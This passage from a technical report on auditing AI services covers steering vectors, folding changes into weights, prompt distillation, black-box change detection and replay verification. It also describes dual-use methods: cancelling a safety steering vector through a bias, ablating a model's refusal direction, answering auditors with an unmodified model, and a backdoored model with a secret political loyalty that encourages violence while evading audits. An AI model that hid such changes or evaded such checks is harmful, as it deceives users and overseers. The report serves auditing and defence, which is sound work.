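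To reproduce an answer, an auditor needs both models, $\lambda$, the sampling rule and the random seed (the number from which the software generates its random draws). Suppose the draw for one word is 0.8, and the software picks the safe word whenever the draw is below that word's probability. In the worked example, $\lambda = 1$ gives the safe word because 0.8 is below 0.90, and $\lambda = 0.5$ gives the unsafe one because 0.8 is above 0.75. An auditor who knows the draw can rule out one of the settings from a single word, but without the draw, either word is possible under both settings. Karvonen and colleagues have built a test on this principle, which a provider could use as part of a proof.

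Selective guidance adds the gate, its threshold and, in the method of Chawla and colleagues, the judge model to the list. It also makes an honest replay more likely to differ from the original run. Two computers can round the same calculation slightly differently, so if a score lies close to the threshold, the gate may open on only one of them, which may change the next word and the rest of the answer. A saved record of the gate's decisions would let the auditor replay the answer using those decisions, and check separately whether each score was close enough to the threshold for rounding to explain any mismatch.

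## Can the same change be moved from one mechanism to another?

An auditor who replays an answer from a provider's log checks only the settings that the log lists. The provider may be able to produce the same behaviour in another way. It could delete a steering vector from its serving software and write the same effect into the model file, or train its system prompt into the weights and truthfully report that it no longer uses one. Finding nothing wrong with one mechanism therefore doesn't rule out changes made through the others.

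### From a steering vector to a bias

Many parts of a neural network compute $Wz + b$, where $z$ is the input, $W$ is a matrix of weights and $b$ is a bias, a list of numbers that the layer adds whatever the input. If the feed-forward part of layer $k$ ends this way, the residual stream after the layer is

$$h_k = h_{k-1} + \Delta_k^{\text{attention}} + Wz + b$$

Steering adds $\alpha v$ to $h_k$. Regrouping the terms gives

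$$h_k + \alpha v = h_{k-1} + \Delta_k^{\text{attention}} + Wz + (b + \alpha v)$$

The right-hand side describes an ordinary, unsteered layer with the bias $b + \alpha v$. Every later layer receives the same numbers, so the steered model and the model with the changed bias give the same output probabilities for every input. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this identity to describe steering, low-rank adapters and fine-tuning with one formula.

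An insider could also disable a safeguard this way. Adding $-\alpha v$ to the bias exactly cancels a steering vector of $\alpha v$. An auditor would find the right vector switched on at the right layer and strength, but it would have no effect.

The identity holds only if the vector and its strength are the same for every token. CounterSteer doesn't meet this condition because it edits only the text that came from a tool. The layer also needs a bias that goes straight into the residual stream. Gemma and Llama models have no such biases (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025, *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*), so a provider would have to add one, and anyone comparing the file with the published design could see the extra entries. The lack of biases probably explains why Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*,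 write that weights cannot absorb a constant offset. That is true of weight matrices, whose contribution $Wz$ depends on the input, but a bias can absorb the offset.

Some steering that varies with the input can also be moved into the weights. *WAQS* (Zhu and Khalili, 2026) studies shifts of the form $2\alpha W_p x + \alpha w_p$, where $x = Wz + b$ is a layer's output. Adding such a shift to $x$ is equivalent to replacing the layer's matrix with $(I + 2\alpha W_p)W$ and its bias with $(I + 2\alpha W_p)b + \alpha w_p$. The result is a standard model file that needs no special serving code. The method is exact for the output of a single layer, but generally not for the whole residual stream, because the stream from the previous layer, $h_{k-1}$, is carried forward without passing through a matrix that could absorb the change.

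### Removing a direction

Steering can also remove the part of the activations that lies along a given direction. If $d$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the software replaces $h$ with $h - dd^\top h = Ph$, where $P = I - dd^\top$.

The residual stream is a sum of the token's embedding $e$ (the vector the model looks up for it) and everything that the attention and feed-forward parts have added. Multiplying by $P$ therefore acts on each term separately:

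$$P\Big(e + \sum_i W_i z_i\Big) = Pe + \sum_i (PW_i)\,z_i$$

A provider can thus replace every matrix $W_i$ that writes to the stream with $W_i - dd^\top W_i$, do the same to the embeddings, and stop editing activations. The first layer then reads the same cleaned stream as before and computes the same $z$, so the same holds for each later layer in turn. In a stream of two numbers with $d = (1, 0)$, the edit sets the first row of each matrix to zero, so no layer can write to the first number.

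The conversion is exact only if the runtime version removes one fixed direction at every layer and token, and the weight version covers everything that writes to the stream. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) lists these components as the embeddings, any positional embeddings, the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward parts, and any output biases. Each layer of the gpt-oss models has several alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, so *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) edits each expert's matrix in gpt-oss-20b. The simple edit is not exact for the Gemma design that Goldwaser and colleagues analyse, because the model rescales each number of the feed-forward output before adding it to the stream, which can bring the direction back.

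An auditor who knows $d$ can check the weights for the edit, since $d^\top W$ should be zero. But if someone has since trained the model further, the auditor can infer little about its behaviour from finding the edit. Glass and colleagues weakened or removed the refusal direction in five models, and the share of harmful requests they refused fell from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary data in which roughly 0.1% of the examples were refusals. The refusal rate rose to 61%, although the training had reversed less than 1% of the edit. A separate run with reinforcement learning also left the edit almost intact, but the refusal rate stayed at 7%.

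### Training a prompt into the weights

A system prompt has no fixed vector, because its effect depends on the conversation. A provider can still train it into the weights by collecting the model's answers under the prompt, deleting the prompt from the records and fine-tuning on what is left. If $c$ is the prompt, $x$ a request and $\pi$ the original model, the expected training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c,x)}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid c,x)\big) + \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid c,x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

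The first term, the entropy of the prompted answers, doesn't depend on the weights $\theta$. The second is zero only if the new model without the prompt gives every answer the same probability as the original model with it. Perfect training would therefore copy the prompt's effect exactly. Real training uses a limited set of requests, so there is no guarantee that the effect is copied for requests unlike them.

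*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) calls this kind of training context distillation. It differs from fine-tuning on the text of the prompt, which would teach the model to write more text like the prompt.

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, Microsoft Research, 2026) describes a newer version. The new model writes its own answers without the prompt, then is trained to move its token probabilities towards those of the prompted model. Training took 50 steps of 128 examples. The table gives accuracy in percent.

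| Model and task | No prompt | With prompt | Prompt trained into the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical questions | 68.4 | 72.2 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical questions | 46.4 | 52.6 | 62.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, spotting harmful content | 70.7 | 75.3 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, spotting harmful content | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.1 |

The trained models did better than the prompted ones they were imitating, presumably because they had been trained on the same kind of question. The improvement is good for the provider, but it also means the copies were not exact.

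Another approach calculates the new weights directly. *Learning without training* (2025) proves for a simplified model that a prompt's effect equals a change in the weights, and Goldwaser and colleagues extend the proof to modern designs. If a matrix $W$ receives $z$ without the prompt and $z_C$ with it, the change is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(z_C - z)z^\top}{\|z\|^2}$$

so that $(W + \Delta W)z = Wz_C$. A further adjustment makes the rest of the layer match. However, $z$ and $z_C$ change with every token, so the software has to recalculate the weights each time, and it needs the prompt to do so. This does not give a provider a file in which to hide the prompt.

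Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, turned these temporary changes into a single fixed change for a small Gemma model. The fixed change matched the prompt perfectly on adding and multiplying numbers. It scored 92.7% on translating French words, compared with 97.4% for the prompt, and only 47.6% on naming capitals, compared with 79.0%.

A company may have ordinary reasons to train a prompt into the weights. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, mention that a prompt slows the service, costs money and may expose sensitive instructions to users. They also found that putting the prompt back made the trained model less accurate in 8 of 14 set-ups, because the training had only controlled its behaviour without the prompt. This might help an auditor, who could supply a suspected prompt and look for an unusual drop in accuracy. The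 test would miss many cases, though, and adding a term to the training objective reduced the drop in 12 of the 14 set-ups.

Changes can also move out of the weights. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) trains vectors that, when placed in the original model's system message, make it imitate a version that had further training. *First-Order Steering* (2026) converts weight changes into approximate steering vectors and bounds the error. So a service may behave like a fine-tuned model even if its model file's fingerprint matches the public original. *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* (2025) starts from a long prompt rather than changed weights, and compresses it into one learned token.

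### Mixing logits and mixing weights

Guidance that mixes two models' logits can move into a single weight file, but the result is exact only in a narrow case. A model's last layer multiplies the final state $h$ by a matrix $U$ to get the logits. If models A and B differ only in $U$, they compute the same $h$, and

$$(1-\lambda)U_A h + \lambda U_B h = \big[(1-\lambda)U_A + \lambda U_B\big]h$$

The left side mixes the logits of two running models, and the right side is one model with mixed weights. The ratio $\lambda$ must be the same for every token. Similarly, a fixed bonus for one token, such as part of a brand name, is a bias on the last layer.

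If earlier layers differ, the two models compute different values of $h$ and the regrouping fails. Consider a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn. Model A's weights are 1 and 1, and model B's are 3 and 3, so an input of 1 gives outputs of 1 and 9. The average output is 5, but the average weights are 2 and 2, which give 4. In general the gap is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

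where $\delta$ is the difference between the models' weights and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. For small differences, halving the distance between the models reduces the gap to about a quarter.

Tests on image classifiers are consistent with this. In *Model soups* (2022), averaging the weights of many fine-tunes of one model gave 79.97% accuracy on the ImageNet test, and averaging their logits gave 81.19%. On images unlike the training data, averaging the weights did slightly better, with 51.45% against 50.77%. *BUMP* (2026) compared the full predicted probabilities of small classifiers and found that weight mixing stayed much further from an equal mix of logits than other logit mixes did. Two services could therefore have similar accuracy but differ on many individual answers.

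### Reinforcement learning as steering

The result of a long training run can sometimes fit into a few fixed vectors. Diffusion transformers create images by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Developers often improve them with reinforcement learning, which changes the weights to raise a reward, such as a score for spelling the words in an image correctly. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) studied six image models that others had trained this way. For each model, they froze the weights from before that training and fitted steering vectors to imitate the trained model's output.

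These vectors recovered 90.0–96.3% of the gain in reward. They were the same for every prompt and token, though they varied between layers and between early and late steps. A fixed vector can still improve different images in different ways because the frozen model combines it with each prompt. For one image model, the vectors contained 0.29 million numbers, compared with 18.8 million in the adapter they replaced. They also reproduced side effects, including a loss of colour.

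The usual method, averaging activation differences, recovered only 12–79% of the gain, so an auditor who tried only that method might wrongly conclude that steering could not explain the change. The vectors also did less well when supervised fine-tuning had taught a model to draw a new person, recovering 68–83% of that gain, which was less than an adapter of the same size recovered.

Meral and colleagues did not test language models, but they cite related work on them. Sinii and colleagues trained steering vectors with a mathematics reward and matched or nearly matched full reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues closed most of the gap to trained reasoning models, but they used a classifier to decide where to add each vector, so the steering was not constant. It seems plausible that steering can reproduce much of what reinforcement learning adds when a language model already has most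 of the skill. The case is weaker for chat training as a whole, which usually includes supervised fine-tuning and often preference optimisation, a method Meral and colleagues did not test. A steered model could also earn a similar reward to a trained one while giving different answers.

### Does it matter that most copies are approximate?

These conversions matter in practice even though few are exact and some need a training run. Someone who wants to prove that two services are identical needs an exact conversion, but a company that wants its assistant to favour one product only needs that preference to remain after the conversion.

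Moving a change also takes a modest amount of computing. Folding a vector into a bias takes one addition per number in the vector. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) used prompt distillation to teach an 8-billion-parameter model the contents of documents, which took 24 hours on one graphics processor. The largest models would need far more computing, but their providers already carry out much longer training runs. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), steering came within 0.2–0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% as many parameters, although the paper warns that its theory may fail for large changes.

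The objection is more persuasive for settings that change from one request to the next. For example, the hidden limits that Anthropic had planned for Claude Fable 5 would have applied only to certain requests. A single weight file serves every request, so a provider that moved such a limit into the weights would have to send the flagged requests to a second file or train the model to recognise them. Zhu and Khalili also prove that a steering rule that follows the gradient of a score can be folded into a linear layer only if the score is quadratic or simpler. More complicated rules need code that runs with the model. Inspecting the serving software can therefore rule out some mechanisms, but something else could still produce a similar effect.

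### Fixing the whole configuration

If a rule names one mechanism, a company can easily comply without changing the model's behaviour. The EU's code of practice calls for companies to report "the system prompt", but a company that had trained its prompt into the weights could truthfully report that it had none. It would still have to describe how it intends the model to operate, a requirement that is harder to avoid.

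An auditor therefore has to fix every part of the configuration at the same time and test the combination:

- the weights of every model involved, including biases, adapters, guides and judges;
- the tokenizer, the chat template, and all the tokens or learned vectors that the software adds to the conversation;
- each steering vector, with its sign, strength, layer and the tokens it acts on;
- the mixing ratios, thresholds and sampling rules used during decoding;
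- the serving code, and the rules that decide which of these settings apply to a request.

A provider could commit to the whole list by publishing one fingerprint. If it later moves a vector into a bias to save time, the fingerprint will change even though the behaviour should not. The auditor can then repeat the addition and compare the two versions on a sample of requests, which takes much less work than a new audit. After prompt distillation, the auditor has no such calculation to repeat and must test the model again.

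## What can outsiders detect from a model's answers alone?

An auditor with access to the whole configuration can compare one version with the next, but most outsiders have only a chat window or an API and must work from the answers. Answers vary at random even under a single setting, so outsiders can use statistical tests to estimate whether two batches of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

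### Testing for a change in the system prompt

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, use such a test to look for ideological changes to a system prompt. Levin and colleagues had designed it for another purpose, to check whether a company was using somebody else's secret prompt. It has six steps:

1. The auditor chooses a few open-ended questions on a sensitive topic. Kröger and Barkett had GPT-4o write five per topic, such as whether religious traditions should influence national laws.
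2. The auditor puts each question to the model several times and keeps the answers as a baseline. Later, the auditor asks the same questions again.
3. A separate model turns each answer into an embedding, a vector that is similar for texts of similar meaning.
4. The auditor averages the vectors in each batch and calculates the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and lower if they diverge.
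5. For each question, the auditor pools the old and new answers, deals them at random into two new batches and calculates the similarity again, repeating this many times.
6. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which the similarity is as low as the real one or lower. If it is below 5%, the auditor concludes that the answers have changed.

Suppose an auditor asks a model the same question four times before a suspected change and four times after it, and scores how strongly each answer favours a political party. The old answers score 1, 2, 2 and 3, and the new ones score 6, 7, 7 and 8. If the model hasn't changed, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, and the real split should look like any other. There are 70 ways to divide eight answers into two groups of four, and only the real split and the same split with the labels swapped separate the scores this sharply, so the p-value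 is 2/70, or 2.9%. With three answers in each group there would be only 20 ways, and the p-value could not fall below 10% however large the change. Using several questions solves this, because the numbers of possible splits for each question multiply together.

Kröger and Barkett compared neutral system prompts with biased ones, using pairs of identical prompts as controls. The religious prompts gave the model a faith or worldview. The political prompts made it sympathise with a conspiracy theory or political controversy without mentioning it, and the test questions covered general subjects such as economic inequality.

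| Change to the prompt | Model | Changes detected | False alarms on identical prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Political | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Political | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Political | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Grok 4's real prompt, edited | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

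In total, the test missed 10 of 454 changes and raised 5 false alarms on 196 controls. The Grok result is weaker than it looks because all 37 successes repeat a single comparison, between the prompt xAI had published and one biased version that Kröger and Barkett wrote themselves. Their edit was also heavy-handed, adding several instructions to favour traditional values and "Judeo-Christian ethics", and a real manipulator might change much less.

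The experiments changed only the model's prompt. The test doesn't depend on how the provider makes a change, so it might also detect a steering vector or a new mix of weights, but these results don't show how well.

The test can also react to changes that don't matter. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt could produce a detectable shift. Chen, Gao and colleagues studied how the owner of a prompt might recognise a copy of it from a model's answers in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026). On one set of short, structured answers, their method scored 0.978, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding one sentence that asked for a formal tone could cut this to 0.547. A change of style can evidently affect answers about as much as a change of substance, so somebody has to read the flagged answers to judge whether the change matters.

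### Watching for any change at all

An auditor who only wants to know whether something has changed needs far less text. Some services return logprobs with each answer. These are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens, including those it did not pick. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the logprobs. The logprobs vary slightly even when nothing has changed, partly because a server processes many users' requests together, so the researchers average the logprobs from several replies and apply a permutation test to the averages.

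The method was tested on five small open-weight models altered in known ways, such as by fine-tuning them or deleting some of their weights. It scored 0.915 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, and it could often detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking one model every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices. Model Equality Testing, an earlier method that compares longer text answers, scored 0.670 and would cost $146.

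The researchers then watched 189 endpoints (each is one model as served by one company) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. The company hosting an open-weight model can change the serving software or compress the weights to save money, even though the original weights are public. Most of the 189 endpoints belonged to companies that mainly host open-weight models, which explains part of the imbalance. But those endpoints also changed more often, about once a year each, compared with about once every four years at OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure.

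In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Logprob tracking works only if the provider returns logprobs, and only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter did. A provider can also unintentionally make the method more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

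*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes B3IT, a later method that needs only the text of the answers. It uses border inputs, which are prompts that leave two tokens almost exactly tied as the most likely first word of the answer. Suppose the two tokens have equal logits and an update raises one of them by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and an auditor would need hundreds of thousands of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the software divides the difference by 0.001 before computing probabilities, so the token's probability jumps from 50% to over 99.99%, and a model that used to give each word about equally often now gives the same one almost every time.

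Rounding and small variations between runs produce many ties in practice, although exact ties should almost never occur in theory. To find them, B3IT sends short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get more than one answer, called border inputs. This worked on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. Each later check sends five border inputs three times each. A single input would not be enough, because three draws from an evenly tied pair are identical a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening for all five inputs in the same check is only about one in a thousand.

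In tests on altered models, B3IT scored 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best competing text-only method scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year. The researchers also monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, in which the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

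The controlled tests of both methods altered only weights, so they provide no direct evidence that either method can detect steering vectors or decoding-time guidance. B3IT also needs control over the temperature, which Claude Opus 4.7 no longer offers. Both methods monitor developer APIs, which a new line in a consumer chatbot's prompt may not affect.

### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

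An auditor can also compare a service with another endpoint known to run the right model, rather than with the service's own past. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, does this by asking for random choices, such as a number between 1 and 100. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each is biased in its own way. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47.

Bruckner put ten such tasks to 165 models in four languages. With the full set, the equal error rate was 7.3%, meaning the method could be set to reject 7.3% of genuine models and accept 7.3% of impostors. With about 120 one-word questions, the rate was 10.6%. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use five multiple-choice questions, each asked 50 times. On 16 recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the answers clearly separated honest services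 from those that had substituted another model. They estimated the cost of an audit for four models, and it ranged from $0.003 to $0.048.

Estimates of how many commercial services fail such tests vary widely. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of companies serving the same model and found that 10 pairs differed more than some pairs of entirely different models do. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used questions about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, including ones the model consistently gets wrong, and found 7 of 28 endpoints inconsistent with their references. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged 14 of 15 pairs, but it attributes the differences to compressed weights and low-level software, so its figure does not imply widespread cheating. A sensitive enough test will distinguish almost any two services, so an auditor has to decide in advance how large a difference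 matters.

### How many alarms are false?

At the 5% level, a test flags an unchanged model one time in twenty. An auditor who tests 20 topics every day should therefore expect an average of one false alarm a day, or 365 a year. If the tests are independent, at least one will occur on 64% of days. Real changes are much rarer. The logprob study found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, so an auditor who investigated every alarm would spend nearly all of that time on false ones.

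The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 topics, it falls to 0.25%, which gives a false alarm about every 20 days. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, the auditor must divide by all 7,300 tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.0007%. Measuring a p-value that small takes at least 146,000 shuffles. A test this strict will also miss more of the subtle changes unless the auditor collects many more answers.

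Another approach treats the daily results as one continuous record. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring as detecting when answers start to come from a different distribution. The auditor updates a running score with each new observation and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change.

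Both monitoring studies used strict rules for counting a change. The logprob study flagged a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. B3IT's live study counted a change only if the answers had been stable for at least four days before it and stayed different for at least four days after. This rule filters out brief fluctuations, but it would also have missed the May 2025 edit that made Grok talk about South Africa for several hours.

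The baseline can cause false alarms too. If the first batch happens to be unrepresentative, every later batch will look different from it. The alarms will then repeat daily and can look like independent confirmation, even though they all result from the same baseline. A large baseline reduces this risk. Miao and colleagues collect 1,000 answers to each question for the reference and only 50 for each audit.

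### What caused the change?

A low p-value is evidence that the answers changed, but it doesn't show why. The provider may have edited the system prompt, added a steering vector or moved the model to different hardware. One of the 37 changes in the logprob study was probably trivial, since the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

Miao and colleagues measured how often their test flags a service that runs the right model under a different setting. They applied up to 26 changes to four models, and the results depended heavily on the model. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit under every change they classed as large, such as a system prompt telling it to prefer the last option. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits under each minor change, such as a neutral system prompt. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek Flash also passed every audit under some of the large changes.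 So the test gives only weak evidence that the setting is the same when a service passes, or that the model is different when it fails.

Using two kinds of test may help outsiders tell a changed prompt from a changed model. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) offer a model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and record which one it picks. Training gives each model its own preferences, and a new system prompt usually leaves them unchanged. When the researchers added hidden system prompts to five models without changing the weights, the tool test wrongly reported a different model in 7% of cases, compared with 67% and 53% for two text-based tests. So if a text test reports a different model and the tool test doesn't, a change of prompt is more likely than a change of model. This is only a rule of thumb because the study covered just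 five models, and a prompt that mentioned tools could easily make it fail.

If two mechanisms produce the same output probabilities, an outsider cannot tell from the answers which one the provider uses, no matter how many questions they ask. For example, a constant steering vector and the same vector folded into a bias produce identical probabilities.

### Settings that rarely act

All these tests assume that the auditor's questions bring out the change. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how many questions an auditor needs when a setting acts only on certain inputs. If a randomly chosen question triggers it with probability $\varepsilon$, and the auditor accepts a chance $\eta$ of never triggering it, the number of questions $m$ must satisfy

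$$m \geq \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Anthropic expected its planned hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 to affect about 0.03% of traffic. An auditor sending ordinary requests would need about 10,000 of them ($\ln(20)/0.0003$) for a 95% chance of triggering the limits. About three of the answers would be affected, and the auditor would probably overlook them because they would only be less helpful than usual. Sending an unrelated prompt such as the letter "x" every hour would never reveal the limits, but an auditor who already suspected them could find affected answers much sooner by asking about building language models.

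Srivastava also considers triggers scattered among possible inputs as if by a random function. In that case, an auditor who adapts each question to the previous answers has no better chance per question of finding a trigger than one who picks questions at random.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested a more realistic case. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5 to secretly favour one politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit this politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. It did so in about 70% of the test conversations with such users, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. In ordinary conversations, its token probabilities barely differed from the original model's.

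The researchers then audited the models with five techniques, including direct questions and writing the start of the model's answer for it. None revealed the loyalty in 30 attempts per model, even when the auditor knew which kind of user would trigger it but not which politician it served. Knowing the politician's name raised the best technique's success rate to 17%, but many techniques still found nothing. An automated auditor that knew both facts saw the behaviour in 40–50% of its conversations. These results were hard to interpret, though, because the smallest model gave similar-looking answers in 70% of conversations before any loyalty training.

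These samples are small, and the loyalty appeared less reliably in the automated auditor's conversations than in the researchers' own tests. Some audits may therefore have failed because the loyalty was fragile rather than well hidden. Checking the training data worked better. When 12.5% of the training conversations were poisoned, five of the seven that an AI monitor rated most worrying were poisoned. But outsiders rarely have the training data, and a provider could create a similar loyalty without any by adding a conditional line to a system prompt.

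A rare change is easier to detect if it affects requests at random, because any question can then trigger it and asking more questions makes detection more likely. In simulations by Fang and colleagues, their test detected a substitute model 95% of the time even when that model handled only 15% of requests.

### When the auditor cannot trust the baseline or the service

A test for change uses the first batch of answers as its baseline. If a provider launches a model with a political slant already in its prompt, later batches will match the first and the test won't detect the slant. For an open-weight model, the auditor can run the published weights and use those answers as the baseline instead. For a closed model, the usual baseline is the developer's own API, so the auditor can detect changes made by a reseller but not those made by the developer.

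As a partial remedy, Kröger and Barkett suggest comparing a model's answers with the positions of political parties instead of with its own earlier answers. This could reveal a slant that was present from the start. They warn that existing tests of this kind seem too expensive to run often and may miss small changes of emphasis.

A provider could also easily spot an auditor who sends the letter "x" every hour, and either answer with the unmodified model or return logprobs stored before the change. Chauvin and colleagues reply that such tricks risk creating inconsistencies that someone else might notice, and that getting caught would damage a company's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

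Natural-looking questions are harder to filter. Bruckner argues that an auditor can reword a request for a random colour endlessly, and that a provider could imitate the right model's answers to every version only by, in effect, running that model. But Bruckner did not test whether the fingerprint survives rewording. The argument is also about model substitution. A provider hiding a steering vector or a line in its prompt would already have the right model and would only need to switch the adjustment off whenever a request looked like an audit. Spreading the questions across many ordinary users' accounts would make this harder, but Miao and colleagues still list services that recognise audit requests among their unsolved problems.

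## What can a provider prove about the setting in force?

Evidence attached to individual answers can cover those given to ordinary users, so a provider gains nothing by behaving well only when it recognises an auditor.

Evidence of the setting in force usually starts with a commitment. The provider adds a long random number, called a salt, to its configuration and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the two together. This commits the provider to that configuration without revealing it. The salt matters most for short secrets such as a system prompt. Without it, anyone who had extracted a likely version of the prompt could calculate its fingerprint and check whether it matched.

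A commitment doesn't prove that the configuration produced a particular answer. An auditor who has the model can check this by rerunning it with the same configuration and input and comparing the results. Secure hardware can sign a statement about the program that ran, but users then have to trust the hardware's maker. A cryptographic proof doesn't require trust in an auditor or a hardware maker, but producing it takes far more computation than generating the answer.

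### Replaying the answer

Small differences in rounding can change a model's output from one run to the next. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests, even though the software always picked the highest-scoring token. A verifier therefore can't rely on rerunning a request and checking that the two texts match.

Their method, Token-DiFR, compares the choice of each token instead. Many serving programs choose a token by adding a random number to every logit and taking the highest total. If the provider and the verifier start from the same random seed, they add the same numbers. The verifier runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model and works out which token $\hat{t}$ it would have chosen at each position. If the provider chose $t^*$, the score is

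$$\delta = \left(\ell_{\hat{t}} + T g_{\hat{t}}\right) - \left(\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}\right)$$

where $\ell$ stands for the verifier's logits, $g$ for the random numbers and $T$ for the temperature. The score is zero when the two choices agree.

Suppose two tokens have logits of 2 and 1, the random numbers are 0.3 and 0.9, and the temperature is 1. The totals are 2.3 and 1.9, so an honest provider picks the first token. If hidden guidance had added 1.5 to the second logit, the second total would have been 3.4 and the provider would have picked the second token. The verifier would then record a score of 0.4, which is 2.3 minus 1.9. Rounding can also change a choice, but only when the totals are almost tied, so it produces very small scores. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from honest runs.

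On three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, honest providers and verifiers chose the same token more than 98% of the time. With 300 tokens, Token-DiFR detected weights compressed to 4 bits, scoring above 0.999 on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1. Detecting compression of the cache alone typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The researchers also raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 and simulated a bug that picked 1% of tokens at random from the top 2 or top 32 candidates.

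Token-DiFR detected all these faults on Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard score missed the temperature change and the two-candidate bug when the verifier accepted several kinds of hardware as legitimate. Allowing for more legitimate variation makes small faults harder to detect.

None of these experiments tested a hidden prompt, a steering vector or a mix of weights. The simulated bug is the closest parallel to selective guidance, since both change a small share of the tokens. Token-DiFR should also expose an undeclared change made through any of the five mechanisms if the change alters enough tokens. The verifier would have to replay answers that the change had affected, and would not learn which mechanism was responsible.

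Activation-DiFR needs even less text. The provider uses a random matrix to compress each token's activations into a few numbers, and sends these with the answer. The verifier compresses its own activations the same way and measures the distance between the two results. The method detected 4-bit compression of the model from just two tokens. A steering vector changes the activations directly, so the method should detect one even when the model's words stay the same, though the researchers did not test this.

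Activation-DiFR doesn't check how the provider chose the words. A provider could write any text, run the declared model over it and send valid numbers. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would defeat the purpose of cheating, because a provider that uses a compressed model to save money would have to run the full model as well. The argument is much weaker for runtime adjustments. A provider that secretly steers its answers towards a political party isn't trying to save computing power, and may be willing to pay for a second run.

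For both methods, the verifier needs the model's weights and the whole conversation, including any hidden prompt. For Token-DiFR, the verifier also needs the seed and the provider's sampling procedure. The user should choose the seed, because the provider could otherwise try several and keep the answer it preferred. No seed is needed at temperature 0, so anyone who can run an open-weight model can already check companies that serve it. But a dishonest company could use the declared settings for requests at temperature 0 and different settings for all others.

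Customers of a closed model can't replay its answers. The provider can replay them to find faults on its own servers, or it can give an auditor the weights and the users' conversations. If it uses an auditor, users have to trust that auditor to reach the right verdict and protect their privacy.

### Signed statements from secure hardware

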